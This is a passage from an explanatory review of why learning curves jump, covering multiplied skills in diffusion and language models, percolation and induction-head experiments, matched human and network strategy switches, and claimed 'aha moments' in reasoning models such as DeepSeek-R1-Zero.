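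A simple calculation shows that this explains a delay better than it explains suddenness. Suppose the chance of using a skill correctly follows the logistic curve

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)),

where *t* is zero when the chance is one half. If a task needs *n* such skills, and a failure in one doesn't make failures in the others more likely, the chance of success is *s*(*t*)^*n*.

| Skills needed | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% | Length of the rise from 10 to 90% |
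|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| 2 | −0.77 | 0.88 | 2.92 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 2.63 | 4.55 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 3.76 | 4.97 | 6.86 | 3.10 |

At time zero, each skill works half the time, but a task that needs ten of them succeeds only about once in 1,000 attempts. The task reaches its midpoint 2.6 units later than a single skill does. Its rise takes 3.2 units instead of 4.4, and requiring more skills cannot shorten it below about 3.1. Needing several skills at once mainly delays the ability, much as exact-match scoring of a long answer does.

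Skills rarely develop at the same time. Suppose nine of the ten skills reach their midpoint at time 0 and the last reaches it at time 10. The task then reaches 50 per cent at time 10 and takes 4.4 units to rise, just as the last skill does. If such a task jumps, the last skill must have jumped too, and we still need to explain why that skill jumped.

### Small blue triangles

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how diffusion models, which are networks that turn random noise into pictures, combine skills. Each picture showed one object, and a three-digit code specified whether it was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The 5,000 training pictures showed large red circles and objects that differed from them in one property. To draw a small blue triangle, the network had to combine three changes it had seen only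 separately.

By the fourth pass through the training data, the network drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it coloured nearly everything red until about the tenth pass. Around the 20th, it could draw blue objects that differed from a large red circle in two properties. Around the 40th, it suddenly began to draw small blue triangles.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture with three simple classifiers, one for each property, and multiplied the probabilities they gave to the right shape, colour and size. The product jumped, while the sum of the three results rose smoothly. Colour was the last property to become correct, which fits the conjunction account. But the product was only about as sudden as the change in colour. For example, if shape and size each have a probability of 0.95 while colour rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the product rises from 0.05 to 0.86. The product is always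 about 0.9 times the probability for colour, so all of its steepness comes from colour.

The network could draw some blue objects about 20 passes before it could draw small blue triangles. This also counts against the simplest version of the account, in which colouring an object blue is a single skill that works on every object once learned. Applying the colour to a less familiar combination apparently took further training.

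To explain the jump, Okawa and colleagues offer a model in which each of *n* basic abilities has a fixed chance *p* of being learned at each step, and the network never loses an ability once it has it. The chance that all of them are in place after *t* steps is

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, this chance reaches one half after 69 steps for one ability, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities.

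Okawa and colleagues describe the curves as much sharper when a task combines more abilities, but this is true only relative to the time before the rise. With one ability, the curve takes 22 times as long to reach 90 per cent as to reach 10 per cent. With ten, it takes 2.9 times as long, so the rise looks steeper on a logarithmic time axis. In ordinary steps, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent lengthens from about 219 to 296. The model also assumes that each basic ability arrives in a single step. In any one run, the combined ability therefore appears abruptly when the last basic ability arrives, and the smooth curve describes many runs together.

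In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues chose training pictures that led the network to associate small size with triangles. It then drew small triangles when the code specified small circles. Further training on other kinds of picture didn't fix the problem, and some of them made the network lose abilities it already had. This failure is more like a mistaken assumption than a missing skill, because the network could draw circles and small objects but had not learned to treat size separately from shape.

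The researchers found a broadly similar order of learning with photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smiling, though one new combination appeared earlier than expected. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) also reports that diffusion models learn the rules of an artificial grammar level by level. Models trained on limited amounts of web text or photographs produced output that was coherent only locally, and the range of coherence grew with training. In these cases, the ability to combine parts grew in stages or continuously.

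### Combinations of skills in language models

Larger language models can often combine skills in ways that their training text is unlikely to have covered, since 10,000 basic skills would form more than 400 trillion possible sets of four. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) ask how quickly models should get better at such combinations as they and their training data grow.

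They assume that each piece of text draws on a few random skills, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model understands it. For example, a question might ask who feared violence in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." They define competence at a combination of skills as the share of questions the model answers correctly about text that requires all of them.

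Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable because people could have continued the text in several ways. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on the questions rise and fall with the rest of the loss. This remaining loss falls by roughly half when the model and its training data both become ten times as large. They prove that, under this assumption, the model improves at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills.

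A simplified calculation shows why. If a model fails at each skill 10 per cent of the time, independently, it fails at a combination of four 34 per cent of the time. Halving the failure rate for each skill cuts this to 19 per cent, and halving it again cuts it to 10 per cent. The combination needs two tenfold increases in scale to reach the failure rate at which the single skill started, but it improves at a similar rate. Arora and Goyal therefore consider "slow emergence" the more accurate term for what happens on most tasks.

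*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats advanced skills, which a model acquires from concepts and more basic skills, as nodes in a graph. A model can do a task only if a path connects every pair of skills that the task needs. This definition leads to a phase transition, because adding links one at a time can suddenly connect a large part of a graph. The theory is about models of different sizes, not the training of a single model, and its conclusion depends on how it defines combining skills.

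### When separate facts join up

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) looked for such a transition in transformers trained on an artificial language. The language had a grammar and rules about which words make sense together. For instance, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The networks also learned to put shuffled sentences back in order and to write sentences around given words. They saw new sentences at each training step, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed set.

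The models produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, just as grammar reached its best level, the share of sentences with compatible subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost zero to nearly 100%. Soon afterwards, performance on the two sentence tasks improved suddenly, including on measures that give partial credit. These tasks seem to have depended on first learning more general knowledge of the language.

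Learning which descriptions fit which things took longer. There were 900 things and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. The training data linked each thing to only some of the properties that suited its class. Lubana and colleagues calculate that a network that only remembered the pairs it had seen could reach 15 to 20 per cent on this measure. The networks eventually reached 30 to 35 per cent, so they must have inferred some pairs they had not seen.

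Such an inference can follow a chain of links. If a man can walk and be stoic, and a lawyer can walk, then the link through walking suggests that a lawyer can be stoic too. Percolation theory describes how separate clusters of links join into one large cluster as links accumulate. Suppose *M* random links connect *E* things with *K* properties. Each thing has on average *M*/*E* links to properties, and each of those leads on to about *M*/*K* other things. The chain keeps growing if one thing leads on average to more than one other, so the threshold is where

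(*M*/*E*) × (*M*/*K*) = 1, or *M* = √(*EK*).

A class with 90 things and 1,800 properties reaches the threshold at about 402 links, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs. With fewer links, each thing connects with few others. As links are added beyond the threshold, a single cluster takes in a growing share of the class, although no individual link is special.

If the networks generalise at this threshold, quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of steps needed. Lubana and colleagues found that it roughly did for matching descriptions to things, but the ability to unscramble sentences that depend on such descriptions took eight times as many steps to appear. When they doubled the number of things, the delay became even more sensitive to the number of properties. They could not explain either result, but suspect that unscrambling needs a further circuit that takes time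 to learn.

In the percolation model, gradual learning of facts produces a sharp start to generalisation. But the large cluster grows from nothing, so the model predicts a bend in the performance curve rather than an instant leap, and the networks' scores on descriptions did climb slowly after the bend. The graph represents links in the training data, so the match in timing is indirect evidence that similar connections formed inside the networks.

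### Supplying parts of a circuit

The induction circuit is a good test of the conjunction account because it needs several operations to work together. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), a two-layer transformer received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third character that matched one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help.

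The network soon learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave it 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped", using a network with a single attention head in its second layer. Clamping holds a part's internal values where they would be if the part already worked, while training continues to change the rest.

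| Part supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The first layer's note about the preceding token | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Everything except copying the label | Smoothly from the start |
| Everything except matching the characters in the second layer | Almost smoothly from the start |

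Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three interacting parts, which write the note, match the characters and copy the label. Each part probably develops smoothly if the others are already there. When the researchers supplied only the first layer's attention to the preceding token, without the note, the plateau and drop were much like the original.

These results support the idea that smooth learning of several parts can produce a jump, but they don't fit the idea that the parts develop independently. If they did, the whole circuit would work soon after its slowest part. Instead, each part developed substantially faster by itself than the whole circuit did, so the parts must have slowed one another down. The linear network's two weights slow each other's learning in the same way.

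Changes to the training data can slow the learning of different parts of the circuit. Singh and colleagues found that only matching took longer to learn when they increased the number of character classes, and only copying took longer when they increased the number of labels. Both changes delayed the jump, so no one could tell from the loss curve alone which part had caused the delay.

Some early progress may also contribute nothing to the jump. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) used a similar task with eight labelled items and 32 possible labels. At first, the network learned to pick one of the eight labels in the list at random, which raised accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Its last token also began to attend to labels in general. Then the two attention patterns of the induction circuit appeared, and accuracy rose abruptly.

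Reddy tested whether attention to labels was a step towards the circuit, as it appeared to be, by building a simplified network in which three numbers controlled attention. The jump still happened when Reddy kept the number for general attention to labels at zero. A skill that reliably comes before an ability may therefore be neither part of it nor necessary for it.

Reddy traces the suddenness to three nested scores that are learned in sequence. Attention depends exponentially on scores. If a token chooses among 16 others, for example, raising the score of one from 0 to 2 increases its share of attention from 6 to 33 per cent, and raising it to 4 increases the share to 78 per cent. In the induction circuit, the first layer's attention affects the matching score in the second, which in turn affects the score for the answer. A small improvement at one level can therefore have a large effect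 at the next. Learning one score also makes the next easier to learn, which distinguishes this explanation from one in which independent skills are completed at different times.

### Three products

In these explanations, multiplication can occur in the score, in the set of skills a task needs, or in the learning rule, where each part's rate of growth depends on the other parts. Each case has a different cause and needs a different test.

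| Where the multiplication is | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Exact match on a long answer | Rescore the same outputs by adding up partial successes, and the jump disappears |
| The skills a task needs | An object with the right shape, colour and size | Supply the only missing skill, and the ability appears at once |
| The learning rule | The parts of the induction circuit | Supply one part early, and training builds the others faster |

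The score for small blue triangles multiplies three probabilities, one each for size, color and shape, but a picture of a small blue triangle really does need all three properties. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth additive score deceptive because it gives a small red triangle two-thirds of the marks without any sign that the network can make it blue.

Lubana and colleagues make a related objection to scoring arithmetic by edit distance. If the right answer is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer in value. A smooth score is good evidence of gradual learning only if it measures progress on something the task needs.

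The multiplication in the learning rule best explains a long plateau followed by a steep fall in a continuous loss. A conjunction of independently learned skills would usually produce a milder delay, and multiplication in the score alone would leave the loss unchanged. All three can act together. For example, a network might build a circuit whose parts depend on one another, use it in a task that also needs other skills, and then be scored on a test that gives credit only for perfect answers.

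### A vocabulary spurt without a naming insight

During their second year, children start to learn words much faster. One explanation is that early words lead to a "naming insight", the realisation that things have names. In *Defusing the childhood vocabulary explosion*, McMurray (2007) argues that no special change is necessary, because learning will accelerate if children learn many words in parallel and only a few of them are easy.

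McMurray simulated 10,000 words that differed in how long they took to learn. Most took around 4,000 steps and a few took much less. Every word gained one point at each step, and the simulated child knew a word once it had enough points. The child learned about 1,500 words in the first 2,600 steps, or 0.6 words a step, and roughly another 3,500 in the next 1,400, or 2.5 words a step, even though progress on each word was constant.

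Vocabulary still accelerated when each new word made the remaining ones slightly harder to learn. It also accelerated in a simulation based on how often 2,000 common English words occur in speech to adults and to children. These simulations show that acceleration alone is not evidence of a naming insight, but they don't show that children never have one.

The vocabulary spurt differs from a task that requires several skills at once, because each word adds to the child's total even if the child knows none of the others. The number of different tasks a model can do is also a total, but it can accelerate more strongly if the tasks combine skills. Ten skills can form 120 different sets of three, while 20 can form 1,140. A model that learns skills at a steady rate could therefore master new tasks at an increasing rate, even if it can do each task as soon as it has the right skills.

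### Is a new combination an insight?

Such changes might be called insights because human insight also often combines things a person already knows. Some researchers describe restructuring as a new combination of concepts, and the mathematicians at the blackboard mostly connected things they had already written. A small blue triangle is likewise a new combination of familiar properties. Lubana and colleagues use the word "emergent" more strictly, only for cases in which a model learns a structure underlying its data and improves on several tasks together as a result. Learning such a structure is closer to gaining a new understanding than improving on one test is.

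However, an ability that combines several skills may not need any new representation. A learner driver might be able to steer, brake and use the mirrors but not yet work the clutch. After enough practice with the clutch, the learner can drive without having changed their idea of driving.

People stuck on a matchstick puzzle can already move a stick, recognise an equals sign and see that VI = VI = VI is true. They still fail because they assume that the plus sign must stay as it is. This suggests a way to distinguish insight from an ability that simply requires several skills at once. Such an ability appears as soon as the last skill is learned, whereas people can have all the skills an insight requires for some time before they put them together.

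To test this, researchers would list the skills in advance and measure each one separately. They would find a checkpoint at which only one skill was missing, supply it without changing the other weights, and see whether the ability appeared without further learning. If it did, the network had lacked only that skill. Otherwise, something else still had to develop, possibly a new way of representing the task.

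Baherwani and colleagues came close to this test when they moved attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. Most of the improvement appeared without further training, as expected if the ability needs all its parts at once. Singh and colleagues supplied parts from the start and continued training, so their results show that the parts help one another develop. They could use the same method to supply a missing part late in the plateau, with training stopped.

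A negative result would be harder to interpret. The supplied skill might be in a form that the rest of the network cannot use, or the list of skills might be incomplete. Windows on Theory points out that researchers may not know how to divide a real task into simpler parts, especially before they have solved it. They also risk explaining every failure by adding one more skill, the skill of combining the others. The delay before Lubana's networks could unscramble sentences might reflect a missing circuit of this kind, but researchers would have to identify and measure that circuit independently before they could use it to explain the delay.

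As a test of people, the hint in the matchstick experiment has the same weakness. Most people who read it still failed. They may have been unable to combine what they knew, or they may have needed another fact, such as that an equation can have two equals signs.

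## Do people and small networks switch strategy in the same way?

Experiments on human insight and on machine jumps usually involve different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether different results come from the learner or the task. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, gave the same task to 99 people and 99 small networks. Both could already do the task one way when an easier way became available, unannounced.

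### A rule that appears without notice

On each trial, people saw a cloud of 200 dots, some of which drifted together along a diagonal. The left key was correct for two opposite directions, and the right key for the other two. A happy or sad face then showed whether the answer was correct. The share of dots that drifted together varied from 45 per cent down to 5 per cent, at which point the motion is very hard to see.

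The dots were either all orange or all purple. For the first 400 trials, the colour was random. After that, orange always went with the left key and purple with the right, so anyone who noticed could ignore the motion. The researchers revealed the rule only after another 400 trials.

While motion was the only clue, people got 60 per cent of the hardest trials right, and practice did not help. A large improvement on these trials therefore had to come from using colour.

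The networks received two numbers on each trial, one for motion and one for colour. Löwe and colleagues adjusted the motion signal so that, before colour became useful, each network was about as accurate as one of the people. They also chose the networks' learning rate to match people's average learning speed. These similarities in accuracy and speed were therefore built into the design and should not be read as findings.

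People could get most trials in this task right without the colour rule, so they were not at an impasse. In that respect the task resembles the gear problems more than the matchstick puzzles. Struggling with the hardest trials might still have prompted people to look for another method, so the researchers ran a version that introduced these trials only later. They also ran a version without feedback. People switched suddenly in both.

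### Locating the switch

To find out when each learner switched, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on the hardest trials:

accuracy = *b* + (*c* − *b*) / (1 + e^(−*m*(*t* − *s*))),

where *b* is the accuracy before the switch, *c* the accuracy after it, *s* the time of the switch and *m* the steepness. At time *s*, accuracy rises at a rate of *m*(*c* − *b*)/4.

Chance fluctuations can make such a curve steep even if nothing has changed. So the researchers ran a control group of 20 people for whom colour never became useful, and counted a switch as sudden only if it was steeper than every curve in that group. They did the same for the networks, with 99 controls.

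| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Accuracy just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy just after the switch | 83% | 86% |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
| Standard deviation of the delay | 95 trials | 105 trials |

As groups, people and networks therefore matched fairly well on suddenness, delay and selectivity (only some learners switched). But a network paired with a person who switched was no more likely to switch than chance would predict.

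The test for suddenness was also easier for people to pass. It required a steeper curve than every control's, and there were only 20 controls for people but 99 for the networks. Even if colour had made no difference, about one person in 21 would have passed, or roughly five of the 99, compared with about one network. Of the 49 people with sudden switches, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour. So did 18 of the other 50, whose improvement may have been more gradual.

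Each point on the fitted curves combined 15 of the hardest trials, spread over about 50 trials and more than two minutes. The curves alone cannot show whether people improved suddenly or gradually over those two minutes, though Löwe and colleagues report that individual records often changed within 15 to 30 seconds. The researchers also excluded 96 people, nearly as many as they kept, who could not judge the easier motions well enough. Earlier experiments without this requirement found similar switches.

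### How the colour gate opens

Each input to the network passes through a weight and a *gate*, a second adjustable number that multiplies the first. With subscript 1 for motion and 2 for colour,

output = *g*₁*w*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*w*₂*x*₂ + noise,

where *x* is the input, *w* the weight and *g* the gate. A positive output means one key and a negative output the other. If *y* is the correct answer, either 1 or −1, training reduces

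½(output − *y*)² + *λ*(|*g*₁| + |*g*₂|).

The second term is a penalty on open gates, known as L1 regularisation, and *λ* sets its strength. The learning rule adjusts the colour weight and gate after each trial by

change in *w*₂ = *αx*₂*g*₂*e* + noise,

change in *g*₂ = *αx*₂*w*₂*e* − *αλ* sign(*g*₂) + noise,

where *e* is *y* minus the output and *α* is the learning rate. Löwe and colleagues set *α* to 0.6 and *λ* to 0.07, so the penalty pulls an open gate towards zero by 0.042 on every trial.

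While colour is random, opening its gate brings no consistent benefit, and the penalty keeps the gate almost shut. The colour weight has no penalty, so noise can gradually move it away from zero without affecting the network's choices. By the time colour became useful, this weight had an average size of 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others, while the colour gates did not differ between the two groups.

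Whether the gate opens depends on this weight. The colour input has a size of about 0.22. If the error *e* is 0.5 (an invented value), the push on the gate is 0.6 × 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.066 times the weight. A weight of 1.2 gives a push of 0.079, which is stronger than the penalty, so the gate starts to open. A weight of 0.4 gives a push of only 0.026, so the gate stays shut unless noise opens it. Once the gate is open, the gate and the weight make each other grow faster, as in the two-weight network that Saxe and colleagues solved.

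Accuracy exaggerates how suddenly this happens, because a choice depends only on whether the output is positive or negative. For example, opening the gate from 0.05 to 0.2 raises accuracy from 60 to 85 per cent if motion gives no information, the colour weight is 1.2 and the output noise has its usual standard deviation of 0.05. In the actual networks, the colour gate averaged 0.2 at the switch and reached 0.7 by the end, so much of the internal change came after the jump in accuracy.

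Löwe and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the networks. When they gave 99 new networks the average weights of those that had switched, but left the gates alone, the share that switched rose from 46 to 71 per cent. Without noise in the learning rule, no network switched, which makes sense because the colour weight would then stay close to its starting value of 0.01, too small to overcome the penalty. Adding noise only to the colour weight and gate still produced switches, but adding it only to the motion weight and gate had very little effect.

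Removing the penalty instead led the networks as a group to find the colour rule sooner, so the variable delay and the split between learners disappeared. A penalty on the square of the gates had the same effect, although performance still rose abruptly. That penalty weakens as a gate closes. At a gate value of 0.01, its pull is only 0.0004, a hundredth of the L1 pull, which is too weak to keep the gate shut for long.

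The role of accumulated noise is less clear. Löwe and colleagues found that the total noise added did not differ between networks that switched and networks that did not, and concluded that momentary fluctuations mattered most. But a negative colour weight works as well as a positive one if the gate is also negative. If the totals kept their signs, positive and negative noise would cancel out across networks and hide a difference in size.

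### Colour in the brain before people use it

Brain scans of people doing a similar task also show a change before the switch. Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues (2015), in *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts*, scanned 36 people as they judged which corner of a frame was nearest to a patch of red or green squares. After about ten minutes, colour began to predict the right key. On some trials the patch was exactly in the centre, so people couldn't choose by position and their choices showed whether they were using colour.

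Eleven people switched to using colour. Their average use of it rose gradually, but individuals switched abruptly at different times. Of the other 25, six had noticed the rule and chosen not to use it.

The researchers trained a program to tell red from green using brain activity from the end of the experiment, when everyone had been told to use colour, and then applied it to earlier scans. Visual areas carried information about colour throughout. In the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the program could detect colour in roughly the last five minutes before people switched. After the switch, it could also detect colour in other frontal areas, and a similar program could no longer detect the corner.

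Schuck and colleagues suggest that the medial prefrontal cortex was simulating the new strategy before people adopted it. They could also use its activity to classify people as switchers or non-switchers about one block of 84 trials before the switch, with up to 73 per cent accuracy. This was better than chance (*P* = 0.01) but would be a weak forecast for any one person, because 25 of the 36 people never switched, so always predicting "no switch" would be right 69 per cent of the time.

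Rats show a similar order of events. In *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, Powell and Redish (2016) found that when rats chose their own strategies, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed before behaviour did. Neither study altered the activity to test whether this would affect the switch, so the change in activity may accompany preparation for a new strategy without causing the switch.

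In the networks, the best match for this brain signal is the colour gate as it begins to open. Löwe and colleagues instead emphasise the colour weight, which they call "silent knowledge". But colour had been random until then, so a large weight at that point was mostly luck and didn't reflect any evidence that colour was useful. Within five trials of the rule change, before accuracy rose, training was pushing the colour gate harder in the networks that would later switch. The motion gate also shrank in these networks, from 0.5 to 0.2, much as information about the corner faded in people who switched.

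The parallel is incomplete because a gate affects the network's choices as soon as it starts to open, even if only slightly. In people, the medial prefrontal cortex may represent colour for several minutes without affecting their choices. This is uncertain because each person saw only about 16 centred patches per block, so a small bias would be easy to miss. People who switched also tended to slow down temporarily beforehand. The networks have no reaction times, so they cannot be used to explain this slowing.

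### What the match leaves open

The close agreement between 49 people and 46 networks is less impressive than it looks, because the network's settings strongly affect how many networks switch. Löwe and colleagues say they set *λ* arbitrarily. Raising *λ* makes switches rarer and later, while increasing the noise can raise the share that switch from none to all. The main experiment used a noise level of 0.05, close to the level above which every network switched. A larger network with 48 hidden units behaved similarly, but only 18 of 99 runs switched suddenly.

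The experiment shows that one gradual learning rule can produce all three features together. This undermines the argument that sudden changes in people's behaviour must come from a separate mechanism for insight. The experiment is much weaker evidence that people use the same process as the network, because other models might produce similar curves. Löwe and colleagues describe some that keep several strategies available and switch between them, and others that combine separate stores of conscious and unconscious knowledge.

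Another objection is that the researchers built the answer into the network by giving it colour as a separate input. The network did not have to learn that clouds of dots have a colour, and it had only one alternative to motion, while people could also have considered the timing of the trials, the order of the answers or the position of particular dots. However, people get colour from their visual system without working it out, as the scans confirm. The objection is therefore stronger for matchstick puzzles, where a solver has to see the plus sign as two movable sticks. Adding dozens of useless inputs would show whether the network still switches suddenly.

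The closed gate is closer to a mistaken assumption than anything in the linear or parity networks. It keeps the network from using information it already receives, and opening it resembles the shift of attention that some psychologists call restructuring. But the gate starts almost shut, at 0.01, and the penalty keeps it that way. People solving matchstick problems treat plus signs as fixed because doing so has worked before, but past success is not why the network ignores colour.

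The model also leaves out awareness, as Löwe and colleagues acknowledge. In a network of this kind, knowledge of the rule can't be separated from its use, but people can know a rule without using it or use it before they notice it. Six people noticed the colour rule but declined to use it. In a further experiment by Schuck and colleagues, three of nine switchers said they had noticed the rule only after they had involuntarily started using it.

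Schuck and colleagues wrote that their results were not direct evidence about insight, because the task has no classic problem to solve. Löwe and colleagues, who include Schuck, later called their version of the task a special case of insight. That description is reasonable for the sudden change in what people attend to, but the delay before it is not much like an impasse, because people who don't know that a better method exists are not stuck in the way that someone who keeps failing at a puzzle is.

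### Is training like solving, learning or growing up?

Someone solving the puzzle VI = VI + VI has all the necessary information from the start. A network in training receives an example and its correct answer at every step, and if the examples stop, its weights stop changing. The network's improvement may therefore come from new information, whereas the puzzle solver can improve only by using the same information differently.

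The contrast isn't absolute. Solvers create some information for themselves by trying moves and checking whether the equation balances. In grokking, networks train repeatedly on a fixed set of examples through the long delay before they generalise, so grokking is the closest that training comes to solving a problem. But the training program still supplies the correct answers and adjusts the weights, while a solver has to decide what to try next.

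Löwe's experiment is closer to ordinary learning over many trials. People and networks saw hundreds of examples of one task and received equivalent feedback, because with only two keys, learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right. The networks had 600 practice trials before the hardest trials began and people had only 200, but people arrived knowing that colours can be signals. Someone might suddenly wonder whether orange means left and check the idea over the next few trials, which would be a brief episode of problem-solving within a long period of learning.

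When a language model is trained from random weights, an early jump in ability seems to have more in common with a new stage of childhood than with solving a puzzle. As in childhood, the material is varied and many abilities grow at once. When induction heads form, the model gains a lasting, general way of using earlier text, much as a child who comes to understand conservation can apply it to juice, clay or coins. The comparison is loose, because a child's brain is not random at birth and children choose much of what they attend to.

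A pause could help distinguish learning from solving in the colour task. After colour had been useful for a while, an experimenter could stop the trials and give everyone a short test without feedback, half of them immediately and half after a rest. If more people in the rested half used colour, some of them must have switched strategy without new examples. Löwe's networks could not switch during a rest, because their weights change only when they complete a trial.

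Löwe and colleagues mention a follow-up study in which people took a daytime nap. The balance between slow and fast brain activity during sleep predicted who would discover the rule. People may continue to work on the task while they sleep, or those who sleep in a certain way may also be more likely to notice the rule when awake.

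## Do reasoning models have insights while they solve a problem?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. While it does this, it resembles a person solving a puzzle more closely than a network in training does. It works on one problem with fixed weights, and nobody gives it new examples or the correct answer along the way, so any switch to a better approach must come from what it already has. Researchers can also give the same model the same problem many times without it remembering earlier attempts, as a person would.

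### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the final answer, and the weights shift to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not first give R1-Zero worked examples of reasoning to imitate. According to *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), the most intriguing result was that the model learned to reflect on its work and correct it, in a humanlike tone. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment".

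*Logic-RL* (2025) points out that "aha moment" has two meanings. It can refer to a sudden gain in reasoning ability during training, or to something the model writes in the middle of an answer, such as "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Only the second meaning concerns a model working on a problem.

There is little evidence that the first kind is sudden. In the training run that *Logic-RL* describes, reflective words steadily became more common, and some self-reflection was present by step 10. *SRPO* (2025) also reports a gradual increase in reflection and backtracking.

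The behaviour wasn't new to R1-Zero either. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in some of its answers. On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often, but Liu and colleagues found that reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

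R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues offer a duller explanation. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and gives each an advantage,

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

It then divides each answer's effect by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a push of −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less, so wrong answers can become longer without any improvement in reasoning.

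### Where the word "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked how often many models used the word "wait" over the course of training. They examined 18 models that had gone through reinforcement learning without first being trained on written examples of reasoning, and whose base models hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never used "wait". Of 14 models that were trained on written examples of reasoning, 13 adopted the word.

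Reinforcement learning can still strengthen the habit once a model has it. In the OLMo-3 family, "wait" first became common in a middle stage of training that included examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from 4.9 to a peak of 17 per 1,000 tokens.

However, a model's use of "wait" can depend on whether the solution so far contains an error. Kou and colleagues gave models a partly finished solution, either correct or with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether they wrote "wait", "hmm" or a similar expression within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these expressions distinguished errors from correct steps better, although the model also became more likely to use them overall.

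Counting words such as "wait" and "aha" is a poor way to measure insight. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that reflective expressions and MATH-500 accuracy rose together under one training method. But *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compares three models that work with images and text. The one that used "aha"-like expressions most often was the least accurate of the three when it used them. In Kou and colleagues' tests, a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 96.4 per cent of MATH-500 while writing "wait" less than once per 1,000 tokens. None of these comparisons shows whether a particular change of approach helped.

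### A million attempts

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for actual changes of strategy. They define an "aha" moment for a given problem and training checkpoint by three conditions:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model nearly always failed the problem.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, it rarely changed strategy partway through an attempt.
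3. At this checkpoint, attempts with a change of strategy succeed more often than attempts in general.

In symbols, the third condition is

*P*(correct | shift) − *P*(correct) > *δ*,

where a shift is a change of strategy within one attempt and *δ* is the smallest gain that counts.

The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles aside to free a car. They also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on mathematics. At each checkpoint, every model made eight attempts at each problem at each of four randomness settings, for more than a million attempts overall. The researchers counted an attempt as containing a shift if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and another language model, GPT-4o, judged that a real change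 of plan followed.

Shifts appeared in 6.31 per cent of attempts. For the smallest model, 2.57 per cent of attempts with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44 per cent of those without one. Moments that met all three conditions appeared in 1.79 per cent of samples.

One of these moments does look like an insight. The task was to find the smallest value of 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 4/*c* + 16/*d* for positive numbers that add up to 1. The model's first approach gave an infinite answer, so it switched to a standard inequality between two kinds of average and reached the correct answer, 64. But the other seven attempts were wrong, and with so few attempts, a single lucky success can meet the third condition.

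The second condition is also an odd test of insight, because a model that had often restructured the same problem successfully at earlier checkpoints would fail it. It requires the behaviour to be new in training, whereas a person's insight only has to be new within the current attempt.

### Do shifts make answers worse?

The gap between 2.57 and 16.44 per cent is misleading because it pools tasks of very different difficulty. About 83 per cent of the smallest model's shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. Even if shifts had made no difference within any task, pooling the tasks would have produced about 11 of the gap's 14 percentage points.

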